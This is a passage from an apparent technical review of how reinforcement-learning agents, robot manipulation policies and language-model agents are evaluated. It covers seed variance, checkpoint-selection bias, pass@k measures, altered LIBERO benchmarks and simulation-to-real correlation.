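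Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much agents trained by the same procedure differ. They trained agents from 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks, using two common algorithms, PPO and SAC. On the task of swinging a pendulum upright, about 30 percent of the PPO runs failed. At a 30 percent failure rate, a laboratory that trains three agents has a 34 percent chance (0.7³) of seeing no failures, and one that trains five has a 17 percent chance.

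A standard deviation is a poor summary of such results. In a simplified version of the pendulum case, 70 percent of agents score 100 and the rest score 0. The mean is 70 and the standard deviation is about 46, so one standard deviation either side of the mean runs from 24 to 116. That range includes impossible scores and leaves out every failed agent. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which here would be the full 100 points.

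### What changed after 2021

Reinforcement-learning researchers knew that results vary by chance between training runs long before they began to report that variation routinely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that most papers used between three and ten training runs per task and compared averages or medians without uncertainty intervals. More runs often required too much computing. Five runs on each of about 50 Atari video games, for example, took more than 1,000 days on a single graphics processor.

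"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" examines how much reported scores depend on chance. Five published algorithms were each trained 100 times on a set of 26 Atari games, and small groups of runs were repeatedly drawn from the results. The median score varied so much between groups that a reliable comparison needed roughly 50 to 100 runs. The algorithm DER was probably better than OTR, although the published scores had ranked OTR higher.

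*RLiable* (Agarwal, 2021) proposes ways to make better use of a few runs. The *stratified bootstrap* draws runs at random from each game's results, putting each one back before the next draw, and calculates the overall score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of these scores forms the confidence interval. The paper explains that with three runs on each of 26 games, the method has 78 scores to draw from. It also proposes the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest, so that one game with very high scores can't dominate the result. The accompanying software, rliable, implements both methods.

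The proposal caught on, and Tanaka and Mahmood now count the bootstrap interval of the interquartile mean among the most popular measures of uncertainty. But they object that many papers use it as if it showed how much individual runs differ. The interval shrinks as researchers add runs, even though the difference between a good agent and a failed one stays the same. The interquartile mean can also hide failures. In the simplified pendulum case, it drops 25 of the 30 failures in every 100 runs and comes out at 90, when the true mean is 70.

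### Robot policies and language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Robotics papers still report many success rates without confidence intervals. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), papers on robot hands typically use 10 to 20 real trials per condition and report no intervals.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) describes a stricter evaluation at the Toyota Research Institute, with 50 real episodes per task, policy and condition, and usually 200 in simulation. The people who ran the robots did not know which policy they were testing. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* quotes the team's warning that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power". Even this study covers only part of the uncertainty, because the team says its distributions describe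 individual trained policies and "do not capture the randomness from the training process".

Some groups include the variation between training seeds in their reported uncertainty. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) trained agents from five seeds and tested each in 100 simulated episodes. It calculated the standard error from the five averages, because treating the 500 episodes as independent would have overstated how thoroughly the method was tested.

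Seeds don't always matter as much as they did for the pendulum. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports success rates for three seeds on three groups of simulated robot tasks, and the rates within each group differed by less than one percentage point. On the group called Goal, all three seeds showed a gain, but only one gain was statistically significant. Three seeds are also too few to rule out an occasional bad run.

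Testers can learn more from a limited number of episodes by running two agents from the same starting conditions and comparing their results in pairs. Only pairs in which one agent succeeds and the other fails help distinguish the agents. In one test in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement*, the new policy succeeded where the baseline failed 19 times, and the reverse happened eight times. If the two were equally good, each of these 27 pairs would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 5.2 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that detecting a difference of 20 points takes about 57 pairs, which is fewer episodes than two separate tests would need.

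Researchers can rarely afford to train a language-model agent repeatedly, and most studies test a fixed model repeatedly instead. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* ran each of 12 agent configurations ten times on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model, Qwen3-32B, scored from 21.4 to 26.4 percent with the same harness and settings. Researchers who compare one run of an old agent with one run of a new agent could easily mistake such a difference for progress.

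The study estimates that, with typical variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, detecting a true improvement of two points takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting one point takes 36. For an agent that solved 34.4 percent of tasks on average, the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, while the binomial formula gives a standard error of 2.1. The binomial figure is larger because it also includes chance in which tasks were selected for the benchmark, which doesn't vary between reruns.

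### Why the best of ten looks better than it is

During training, researchers usually save *checkpoints*, copies of the agent at different stages. They then test the checkpoints and often report the best one.

Suppose a laboratory tests ten checkpoints on 20 episodes each, and every checkpoint has a true success rate of 50 percent. Each checkpoint averages ten successes, but the best of the ten averages 13.4, or about 67 percent, which is 17 points above its true rate purely because of luck.

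The size of the effect depends on how many candidates there are and how noisy each test is. For ten equally good candidates, the best result is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high:

expected best rate ≈ p + 1.54 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 episodes per checkpoint, the best would show about 58 percent. With 20 episodes but 100 checkpoints, it would show about 77. *Let's Play Again* (2019) describes the same pattern in Atari agents, where the bias grows with the number of models and shrinks with more test episodes. (The bias runs in the opposite direction if testers pick out the levels with the lowest measured success.)

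An ordinary confidence interval around the winner's rate doesn't correct for selection. A single checkpoint with a true rate of 50 percent has about a 2 percent chance of succeeding in 15 or more of 20 attempts, which would put its entire 95 percent Wilson interval above 50 percent. With ten such checkpoints, the chance that the best one scores that high is 19 percent.

Agarwal and colleagues found that selection had distorted a published comparison of two algorithms, CURL and DER, in which CURL appeared better. The researchers behind CURL had used a scoring method similar to reporting an agent's maximum, whereas the usual method is to average its final episodes. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, it came out far above CURL's published results, and their experiments strongly favoured DER.

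The laboratory can correct for this by testing the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes and reporting only the new result. In the example, the retest would average 50 percent. The selection itself does no harm, and it tends to find better checkpoints if some are truly better. But the laboratory has to report the retest whatever the result. If it chooses another checkpoint after a disappointing retest, it has to test that one on new episodes too.

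Researchers can also choose checkpoints using data that isn't part of the final test. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains language-model agents to use a command line, picks the checkpoint with the highest success rate on separate validation tasks and uses Terminal-Bench only for the final score. It applies the same rule to the rival methods, so a method that gets worse late in training can still be judged by an earlier checkpoint. *RACE* (2026) ranks robot checkpoints using recorded demonstrations that weren't used in training. This leaves all the robot episodes for the final test, although the ranking may miss the best checkpoint. The TRI LBM Team instead fine-tuned its policies for a fixed number of steps and left better ways of choosing checkpoints to future work.

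Choosing when to stop a test is also a form of selection. If testers check the score after every episode and stop as soon as the new agent is significantly ahead, they will too often declare a winner when the agents are equally good. Sequential tests correct for these repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence. *Physical AI* cites one that needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than comparable methods, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to scores with partial credit.

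### Success in any attempt or in all of them

Researchers sometimes give an agent several attempts at each task and combine the results. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which appeared earlier in the τ-bench results, is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

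For an agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time, pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) is about 99 percent, and pass^5 (success in all five) is about 8 percent. Neither figure means much unless the report states which measure it uses and the value of k. With k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. Rerunning only the failed episodes, which raised the rate from 60 percent to 84, amounts to reporting pass@2 as the success rate.

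pass@k suits work in which failed attempts are cheap and a reliable check can pick out the good one. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can let an agent write five solutions and keep whichever passes. Without such a check, the programmer has five solutions and no way of knowing which one works. A lax check makes matters worse, because every attempt is another chance to slip through. An agent that can't do a task at all, but gets a wrong answer past the check 5 percent of the time, has a pass@5 of about 23 percent.

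pass^k suits work in which every attempt counts, such as handling customers' bookings or carrying glasses. El Filali and Bedar argue that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average looks strong.

The formulas can't be applied to a benchmark's average success rate, because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always solves 60 percent of the tasks and never solves the others, its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 60 percent. Researchers therefore estimate the two measures task by task. If an agent succeeds in c of m attempts at a task, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* uses

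pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. These are the shares of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success, or only successes. With six successes in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 100 percent, since any group of five must include a success when there are only four failures. The estimate of pass^5 is 6/252, or 2.4 percent. Estimates for a single task are rough, and they become useful when averaged over many tasks.

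In that study, the coding model DeepSWE-preview had an average success rate of 34.4 percent with one harness. It solved 52.9 percent of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5 percent in all five (pass^5). If every task had been equally hard for it, those two figures would have been about 88 and 0.5 percent. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so retrying a failed task is much less likely to work than it would be if all tasks were equally hard.

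The choice between the measures can also change which checkpoint is best. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) followed robot policies through their initial training and found that pass@k for large k peaked earlier than the average success rate. Later checkpoints succeeded more often on average, but they failed every one of many attempts from more starting positions. A laboratory that plans to use the policy as it is would choose a late checkpoint, while one that plans to train it further may prefer an earlier one, because checkpoints with similar average success rates can perform quite differently after further training.

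## Does success on the training tasks carry over to changed tasks?

If the test tasks closely resemble the training tasks, even a very precise success rate is weak evidence of how an agent would do on other tasks. In robotics, test tasks are often very similar to the training tasks.

### Testing on the training goals

The robot-arm benchmark Metaworld includes a test with no new situations. In its multi-task version, an agent learns up to 50 tasks, each with 50 goal positions. The test runs one episode for every combination of task and goal position, and according to Metaworld, the agent saw these same positions in training. With ten tasks there are 500 combinations, and as with training mazes, an agent could score 100 percent by memorising a separate movement for each one.

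Such a test is still a reasonable way to find out whether a training method can teach one agent many tasks at once. Metaworld has three other protocols for new situations. One keeps the task but changes the goal positions, and the other two use five tasks that the agent never trained on, with 40 new goals each. In all three, the agent may practise on the new goals before the scored episodes begin, so the success rates measure how well it learns from a little practice rather than how well it does without any.

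In the late 2010s, researchers at OpenAI measured how much worse agents performed on new levels than on their training levels, first in CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, and then in the Procgen games. Agents trained on a few hundred levels did clearly worse on new ones, and the gap narrowed only as the number of training levels grew into the thousands. But the new levels came from the same distribution as the training levels, so the experiments tested agents on new layouts but not on new kinds of change.

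### LIBERO and its altered versions

LIBERO has become the standard simulated test for *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. It has four suites of ten tasks each. Spatial varies the arrangement of the objects, Object varies the objects, Goal varies what the robot should do, and Long contains tasks with several steps. Researchers train a model on recorded demonstrations of these tasks and usually test it for 50 episodes per task, or 2,000 in total.

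Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) objected in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO tests models on their training tasks. The instruction, objects, background and success check stay the same. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by so little that a person can hardly see the difference. A 97 percent success rate on LIBERO therefore shows how well a model performs under almost the same conditions as in training.

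Two groups published altered versions of the benchmark in October 2025. LIBERO-PRO changes the look or size of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings, and it keeps the 50 episodes per task. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, turned the 40 tasks into 10,030 variants and gave each variant one episode. They made seven kinds of change:

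- **Camera:** the camera that films the scene moves up to twice as far away, swings around the scene or tilts.
- **Robot start:** the arm begins with its joints at different angles.
- **Layout:** extra objects appear, or the target object lies somewhere else.
- **Instruction:** a language model rewrites the request, so that a plate might become "the flat surface used for holding food".
- **Lighting, background and image noise:** the light changes colour or direction, walls and tables get new textures, or blur and fog spoil the image.

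### The first results

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, an open-source model, and π0 and π0.5, two models from the company Physical Intelligence. They report that such models score above 90 percent on the standard tests, although Fei and colleagues list OpenVLA at 76.5 percent. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects or changed the task, success rates fell close to zero, except that π0.5 succeeded in 38 percent of episodes on the Goal suite with moved objects. The other two models scored 0 there.

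OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was much more than 0.2 units from its usual place, while π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4 units. Small changes to the task could be just as damaging. A model that could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks failed consistently when a single instruction asked for both.

Fei and colleagues tested ten models and found that the drop in success rate depended strongly on the kind of change. The best model, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, fell from 97.1 percent on LIBERO to 69.6 percent on the variants. It still succeeded 93.3 percent of the time with new background textures, but only 31.9 percent when the arm started in a new pose. π0 fell from 94.2 percent to 53.6 percent overall, and to 6.0 percent with new starting poses.

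π0 solved 68.9 percent of the layout variants in LIBERO-Plus, which is compatible with near-total failure once the target has moved far enough. The layout category combines moved targets with added objects, and the added objects hardly disturbed π0. The size of the displacements may also differ between the two benchmarks.

Most of these tests change one thing at a time, but a new room would change several, so Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, using 2,000 trials for each condition. If two changes act independently, the share of successes that remains under both should be the product of the shares that remain under each. For example, if one change leaves 80 percent and another leaves 60 percent, both should leave 48 percent. The measured results were consistently worse than the product. Multiplying single-change results will therefore probably overestimate performance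 in a new room.

### Better but uneven results in 2026

Newer models lose less when the tasks change. ABot-M0, the policy that Ma and colleagues tested, scored 96.75 percent on LIBERO and 80.03 percent on the 10,030 altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus. On the same two benchmarks, *Libra-VLA* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.2 and 79.5 percent for a model that plans coarse movements first and then refines them. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.5 and 78.4 percent for a model that receives a video of what has happened so far. The table compares these three models with OpenVLA-OFT, the best model in the original LIBERO-Plus results. None of the four had trained on the altered tasks.

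| Success rate (%) | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 | Libra-VLA | SimpleMemVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 97.1 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 97.5 |
| All variants | 69.6 | 80.0 | 79.5 | 78.4 |
| Camera | 56.4 | 65.7 | 68.9 | 76.9 |
| Robot start | 31.9 | 60.8 | 48.8 | 68.4 |
| Instruction | 79.5 | 83.9 | 92.7 | 68.6 |
| Lighting | 88.7 | 94.9 | 97.9 | 96.4 |
| Background | 93.3 | 94.1 | 93.4 | 96.8 |
| Image noise | 75.8 | 90.2 | 86.3 | 74.2 |
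| Layout | 74.2 | 79.1 | 77.5 | 78.0 |

The three newer models succeeded on about 97 percent of the standard tasks and about 80 percent of the variants, which means they failed six to nine times as often on the variants.

The overall figure also depends on how many variants of each kind the benchmark contains. ABot-M0 succeeded in 94.5 percent of the lighting and background variants combined, but in only 63.3 percent of the camera and robot-start variants. With a different mix, the same model could have had any overall rate between these two figures, or even slightly outside that range. The 80 percent is therefore not a forecast of its success rate in any particular workplace, even a simulated one.

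The kinds of change are not fully separate either. Yin and colleagues point out that for every kind except rewritten instructions, the official software adds a short label such as "table 1" to the end of the instruction. A model in the lighting test therefore gets an unusual instruction as well as unusual lighting, which could disadvantage a model that is highly sensitive to the text.

LIBERO-Plus also sorts its variants into five difficulty levels based on how four earlier models did, from Level 1, which all four solved, to Level 5, which none solved. SimpleMemVLA's success rate fell at every step, from 90.5 percent at Level 1 to 56.3 percent at Level 5. It improved on the earlier models by solving more than half of the Level 5 variants, but it failed about one in ten at Level 1. The new model therefore tends to struggle where the older ones did. These results don't show whether those variants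 are hard in themselves or whether models trained on the same demonstrations share the same weaknesses.

### Models that trained on the changes

Some published LIBERO-Plus scores come from models already trained on such changes. Fei and colleagues created more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes and used them to further train a version of OpenVLA-OFT. Its success rate on the variants rose from 67.9 to 79.5 percent.

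The model had mostly learned to handle the kinds of change included in its training set. The gain was by far the largest for camera changes, where success rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent, though the camera angles in training differed from those in the test by only 5 degrees. For changes to the arm's starting pose, which the training set did not include, success rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent.

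Wei and colleagues tested Libra-VLA with and without training on the LIBERO-Plus training set. The training raised its overall success rate only from 79.5 to 82.3 percent, because losses on some changes partly offset gains on others. Success under camera changes rose from 68.9 to 94.5 percent. Success with new starting poses fell from 48.8 to 41.8 percent, and success with rewritten instructions fell from 92.7 to 83.2 percent, even though the training set included rewritten instructions.

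The further-trained OpenVLA-OFT and the original Libra-VLA both scored 79.5 percent, but OpenVLA-OFT had trained on most of these kinds of change, while Libra-VLA had trained only on the standard tasks. Ranking them by score alone would hide this difference. For the changes it trained on, OpenVLA-OFT's result is an in-distribution success rate, which is useful to a company that knows which changes its robot will meet and can train for them. Libra-VLA's result is better evidence about changes that nobody planned for, although it too covers only seven kinds.

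### Did the models memorise, or did the tasks get harder?

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the collapse in success rates on LIBERO-PRO that high LIBERO scores largely reflect memorisation. A drop in the success rate isn't enough to establish this, because the changed task may be harder. SimpleMemVLA succeeded 93 percent of the time with the lightest fog in the camera image and 39 percent with the heaviest. A person steering the arm through the same camera would probably do worse in heavier fog too.

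LIBERO-Plus is also somewhat harder because Fei and colleagues started with 14,000 variants and removed those that all or most of their models could solve. The effect on the scores seems to have been small, however. OpenVLA-OFT averaged 72.9 percent across the seven kinds of change in the first round of results and 69.6 percent on the final benchmark.

One way to separate the two explanations is to check whether any model can do the changed tasks. After training on altered scenes, two models succeeded in 92.8 and 94.5 percent of the camera variants, so nearly all of these tasks must be possible with the images provided, and the earlier failures reflect what the models had learned. For new starting poses, however, the best result in the comparison by Yin and colleagues is 68.9 percent, from the model MemoryVLA++, so some of the remaining variants may be very hard or even impossible.

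The models rely on what they see, so they are not just replaying memorised arm movements. A model that replayed movements without using its cameras would do well when the camera, lighting or background changed, because the objects would still be in their usual places. Fei and colleagues made their extra demonstrations in this way, by replaying recorded movements in altered scenes and keeping the attempts that succeeded. Yet π0 solved only 13.8 percent of the camera variants, and the models they tested almost never succeeded when the researchers replaced all camera images with black frames. What the models learned seems to work only from a familiar viewpoint and with the objects near their familiar positions.

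The best evidence of memorisation comes from tests that change the task without making it harder. Fei and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked the robot for a different object in it, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. The two are about equally difficult to pick up. The success rate fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the episodes they examined, the robot carried out the original task.

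Zhou and colleagues describe similar behaviour. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. When they left the bottle there but replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm picked it up as before. This shows that the model could choose the task without the instruction, though it isn't a failure, because nonsense has no correct response. These examples come from single scenes and don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

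A score that doesn't drop when the task changes can also mislead. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 79.5 percent of the time with rewritten instructions, but it may have done so partly by ignoring them. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether, the model did about as well as before on the Object suite, and a model that ignores the instruction can't be confused by new wording. It did much worse on the Long suite, so it must have used the instructions for some tasks. Libra-VLA's 92.7 percent with rewritten instructions would be stronger evidence of understanding if it came with a good result on swapped objects.

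### What one episode per variant can show

One episode per variant is enough to estimate the average success rate accurately. For ABot-M0, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points if the episodes are independent. But all 10,030 variants come from the same 40 tasks, so this small error doesn't apply to predictions about a new task.

A single episode gives very little evidence of how often a model solves a particular variant. If a model succeeds in 80 percent of episodes overall, it may have an 80 percent chance on every variant, or it may always solve some variants and always fail the others.

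Ma and colleagues found, by accident, duplicate ABot-M0 results for 101 variants, and only three pairs disagreed. If the model had an 80 percent chance of success on every variant, two runs of the same variant would disagree 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), or in about 32 of the 101 cases. The model therefore seems to solve most variants either nearly always or nearly never. This conclusion is tentative because the 101 variants weren't a random sample, and because the official protocol, as Yin and colleagues describe it, fixes each variant's starting state and random seed, which makes repeated runs more alike.

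### Equal on LIBERO, unequal on the variants

Two models with nearly the same LIBERO score can differ widely once the tasks change. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera scored 95.3 percent on LIBERO and UniVLA scored 95.2 percent, but on LIBERO-Plus, which contains variants of the LIBERO tasks, they scored 55.8 and 42.9 percent. The order can also reverse, as when π0 scored higher than a related model, π0-FAST, on LIBERO (94.2 versus 85.5 percent) but lower on LIBERO-Plus (53.6 versus 61.6 percent).

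Scores on the standard tasks are now so close to 100 percent that they have little room to differ. On LIBERO, SimpleMemVLA scores 97.5 percent and Libra-VLA scores 97.2 percent, a difference of six episodes in 2,000 that could easily be due to chance.

A camera on the robot's wrist makes little difference on LIBERO, where OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1 percent with it and 95.3 percent without it. On the camera variants of LIBERO-Plus, the same two versions scored 56.4 and 10.4 percent. These variants move only the camera that films the scene from outside, so a model with a wrist camera still has one familiar view. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.0 to 67.3 percent of episodes. A high score on the camera variants can therefore mean that a model handles new viewpoints well, or only that it can do the tasks without the camera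 that moved.

Models with similar overall success rates on LIBERO-Plus can also differ on particular kinds of change. Libra-VLA and SimpleMemVLA are about one point apart overall, but Libra-VLA did 24 points better with rewritten instructions and SimpleMemVLA did 20 points better with new starting poses. On these results, Libra-VLA would be the better choice for a robot that takes requests from many people, and SimpleMemVLA for an arm whose starting position usually changes.

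## Does success in a test environment predict success in real use?

A success rate in simulation can support the claim that a policy will succeed about as often on a real robot. It can also support the claim that the policy with the best simulated rate will be the best on a real robot. This second claim can be true even if the policies' success rates on the real robot are quite different from their simulated rates.

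### The right rate and the right order

Suppose three robot policies, A, B and C, succeed in 80, 60 and 40 percent of real episodes, but in only 50, 30 and 10 percent of episodes in a simulator with unrealistic lighting. Every simulated rate is 30 points too low, but the order is correct. A laboratory could use the simulated rates to pick the best policy, A, but a warehouse that requires a success rate of at least 70 percent would wrongly reject A if it relied on them.

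Simulated success rates can also be close to the real ones but rank the policies in the wrong order. If three other policies succeed in 62, 60 and 58 percent of real episodes and 59, 60 and 61 percent of simulated ones, every simulated rate is within three points of the real one, but the ranking is reversed.

To find out which claims a simulator supports, researchers run the same policies in simulation and on real robots. They usually summarise the pairs of success rates with the Pearson correlation:

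r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are policy i's simulated and real rates, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies. The correlation is 1 if the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one. It is 1 for A, B and C, even though their simulated rates are all off by 30 points. It is −1 for the other three, whose simulated rates are nearly correct.

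Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced a second measure, the *mean maximum rank violation* or MMRV, because r can change drastically with small amounts of noise when policies are about equally good:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · [1 if the simulator reverses i and j, otherwise 0]

R is the real success rate and N is the number of policies. For each policy, the formula takes the largest real difference between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences over all N policies. A, B and C have an MMRV of 0. In the reversed example, the largest differences are 4, 2 and 4 points, so the MMRV is 3.3 points, usually written 0.033. The simulator's order is completely wrong, but the policy it ranks first has a real success rate only 4 points below the best.

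Neither measure shows whether the simulated rates match the real ones. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates policies for surgical robots, therefore adds the *mean bias error*, the average of simulated rate minus real rate. It is −30 points for A, B and C, and zero for the reversed three because their errors cancel out.

### SIMPLER and errors that depend on the policy

SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of two common robot set-ups, was an early attempt to test real-robot policies this way. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) aimed to preserve the policies' relative performance rather than reproduce their exact real behaviour. They tuned the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements accurately, used photographs of the real background, and matched the colours of the objects and robot. For six policy checkpoints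 on three kinds of task, the correlation between simulated and real success rates (r) averaged 0.924, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) averaged 0.056.

In one of their experiments, simulated success rates moved closer to real ones without the ranking of policies becoming more accurate. The experiment tested three policies on opening and closing drawers. Adding the photographic background cut the average gap between simulated and real success rates from 27.2 to 19.8 points, but MMRV stayed at 0.087. Matching the drawer's texture as well made both figures worse, at 25.3 points and 0.142. Both improved, to 13.6 points and 0.050, only when the researchers also matched the robot's appearance.

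Simulator errors can change the ranking of policies only if they affect some policies more than others. In SIMPLER, the policy Octo-Base never succeeded with the untuned simulated arm but succeeded 29.3 percent of the time with one of the recoloured arms, while RT-1-X was less sensitive to the arm's appearance. Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base was again more sensitive than RT-1-X. The simulator had correctly predicted this weakness, but a badly coloured simulated arm would still have made a comparison unfair to Octo-Base.

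*AutoEval* (2025) describes a more serious case. In the SIMPLER simulator, a policy called Open-π0 did very poorly at putting an eggplant in a sink, but it had a high success rate at the same task on the real robot. Someone using the simulator to choose policies for real trials might have discarded Open-π0.

### Simulated and real rankings in 2025 and 2026

Later simulators look more like the places where the robots work. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns a two- to five-minute video of a real scene into a simulated copy. The researchers tested policies including π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 in six scenes, with 20 real and 50 simulated episodes per policy in each. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. The scores give partial credit, so these correlations don't directly show how well the simulator predicts the share of finished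 tasks.

Nearly all of the same policies succeeded 90 to 95 percent of the time on LIBERO, the benchmark where success rates fell so sharply on altered versions. On real robots, their performance ranged from weak to strong.

When Jain and colleagues gave one policy realistic simulated images while a real arm carried out its movements, performance fell by about 25 percent. Performance did not drop with real images and simulated movements, so the problem was how the simulation looked. The researchers therefore trained every policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. This raised the correlation between simulated and real success, but too much of the training lowered it again.

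*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators using the same five policies: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T. It covers nine tabletop tasks, with changes to the images, layout, instructions or objects, over 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real episodes. The table gives averages over the kinds of change that each simulator supports.

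| Simulator | Correlation r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.128 |

SIMPLER's correlation was far below the 0.924 reported in 2024, which shows that a high correlation with one generation of policies may not hold for the next. The two studies used different policies, tasks and conditions, so the drop doesn't mean the simulator got worse.

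The averages also hide large differences between kinds of change. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the real ranking exactly when the instructions changed, but had no correlation with it when the images changed. In that case, the policy that performed best in real use was ranked fourth. A laboratory would need to know which kind of change its robots will face before trusting the ranking.

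In one experiment, REALM tested policies on a task in which a robot had to put a banana in a box. It then replaced the banana with corn, a zucchini, a hot dog, a carrot or a cucumber, and briefly trained the policies on each new object. The success rates changed, but the ranking of the policies stayed the same. A ranking can therefore be more stable than the rates behind it, at least across objects of similar shape.

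### How much a high correlation proves

A correlation based on five policies is a rough estimate. If r is 0.9, the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.99. The real success rates are uncertain too. *A Practical Recipe* has only five real episodes for each combination of policy, task and change, or about 45 for each policy and kind of change across nine tasks. The standard error of a success rate can be as large as 7.5 percentage points with that many episodes, so some of the apparent ranking errors may come from noise in the real trials.

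Running more simulated episodes makes the estimates of simulated success more stable, but it does not improve the real-world estimates and would not correct a systematic error in the simulator. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports a larger set of simulated tests in which the lowest correlation was 0.897 and the order of the checkpoints stayed the same.

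Including policies that always fail can also make a simulator look better than it is. Their failure in both settings is easy to predict, and they widen the range of success rates over which r is calculated. *Tacinf* (2026), a study of robots with touch sensors, reports r = 0.998 and an MMRV of 0.010 for eight policy variants. Without the two that never succeeded, r is 0.961, which is still very high. But in a study where simulated and real results agreed less closely for the working policies, two policies that always fail could account for most of the correlation.

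A simulator that predicts success may fail to predict accidents. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared simulated and real results in 12 matched cases and found correlations of r = 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. Of the six cases in which one policy clearly had more violations than another in simulation, two showed the same ranking on the real robot. The kinds of accident were similar, though. For example, one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer both in simulation and on the real robot. The simulator was useful for discovering hazards but not for estimating how often they would occur.

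### Simulated leaders on real robots

Wang and colleagues moved two leading systems for language-guided navigation from simulation to a wheeled robot and ran each for 100 episodes in ten places, including a library, a café and a garden. One system, CLASH, chooses intermediate points from panoramic images, and separate software uses a laser scanner to steer the robot to them. The other, JanusVLN, turns images from a single forward-facing camera directly into movements.

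CLASH succeeded in 66 percent of episodes in simulation and 51 percent in reality, while JanusVLN fell from 61 to 22 percent. CLASH did better in both settings, but its lead grew from five percentage points in simulation to 29 in reality.

The real-world test was also harder because 30 of the 100 instructions described a need ("I'm feeling tired") or told the robot to go somewhere and return. Wang and colleagues report rates showing that CLASH and JanusVLN each succeeded on seven of these 30. Subtracting those successes from each system's total shows that CLASH succeeded on 44 of the 70 ordinary step-by-step instructions, or 63 percent, which is almost as high as its rate in simulation. JanusVLN succeeded on 15 of the 70, or 21 percent. Most of CLASH's drop therefore came from the new kinds of instruction, whereas JanusVLN did badly even on the familiar kind.

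Collisions explain much of the difference. A collision ended the episode, and JanusVLN collided in 51 percent of its episodes, compared with 7 percent for CLASH. Some simulators let a robot slide along an obstacle and continue, so the same mistake may not affect the result there. But the comparison doesn't show that CLASH's planning method is better, because CLASH also had a wider view and a laser scanner.

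Even the real-world success rates may overstate how often a robot does what its user wants. A run counts as a success if the robot stops within 3 m of the goal, so a robot told to leave a room can pass while still in the room. When Wang and colleagues also required the robot to stop in a place that fitted the instruction, CLASH's success rate fell from 51 to 37 percent and JanusVLN's from 22 to 17 percent.

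Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, tested an open model with 27 billion parameters that takes in camera images, reasons in words and then chooses where to move a robot's arm. They compared the original model, the model after practice on LIBERO, and the final model, which had also practised two tasks in another simulator, RoboDojo. All the training was in simulation. They then tested each version in 30 trials on a real two-armed robot, 20 picking up objects and ten aligning blocks.

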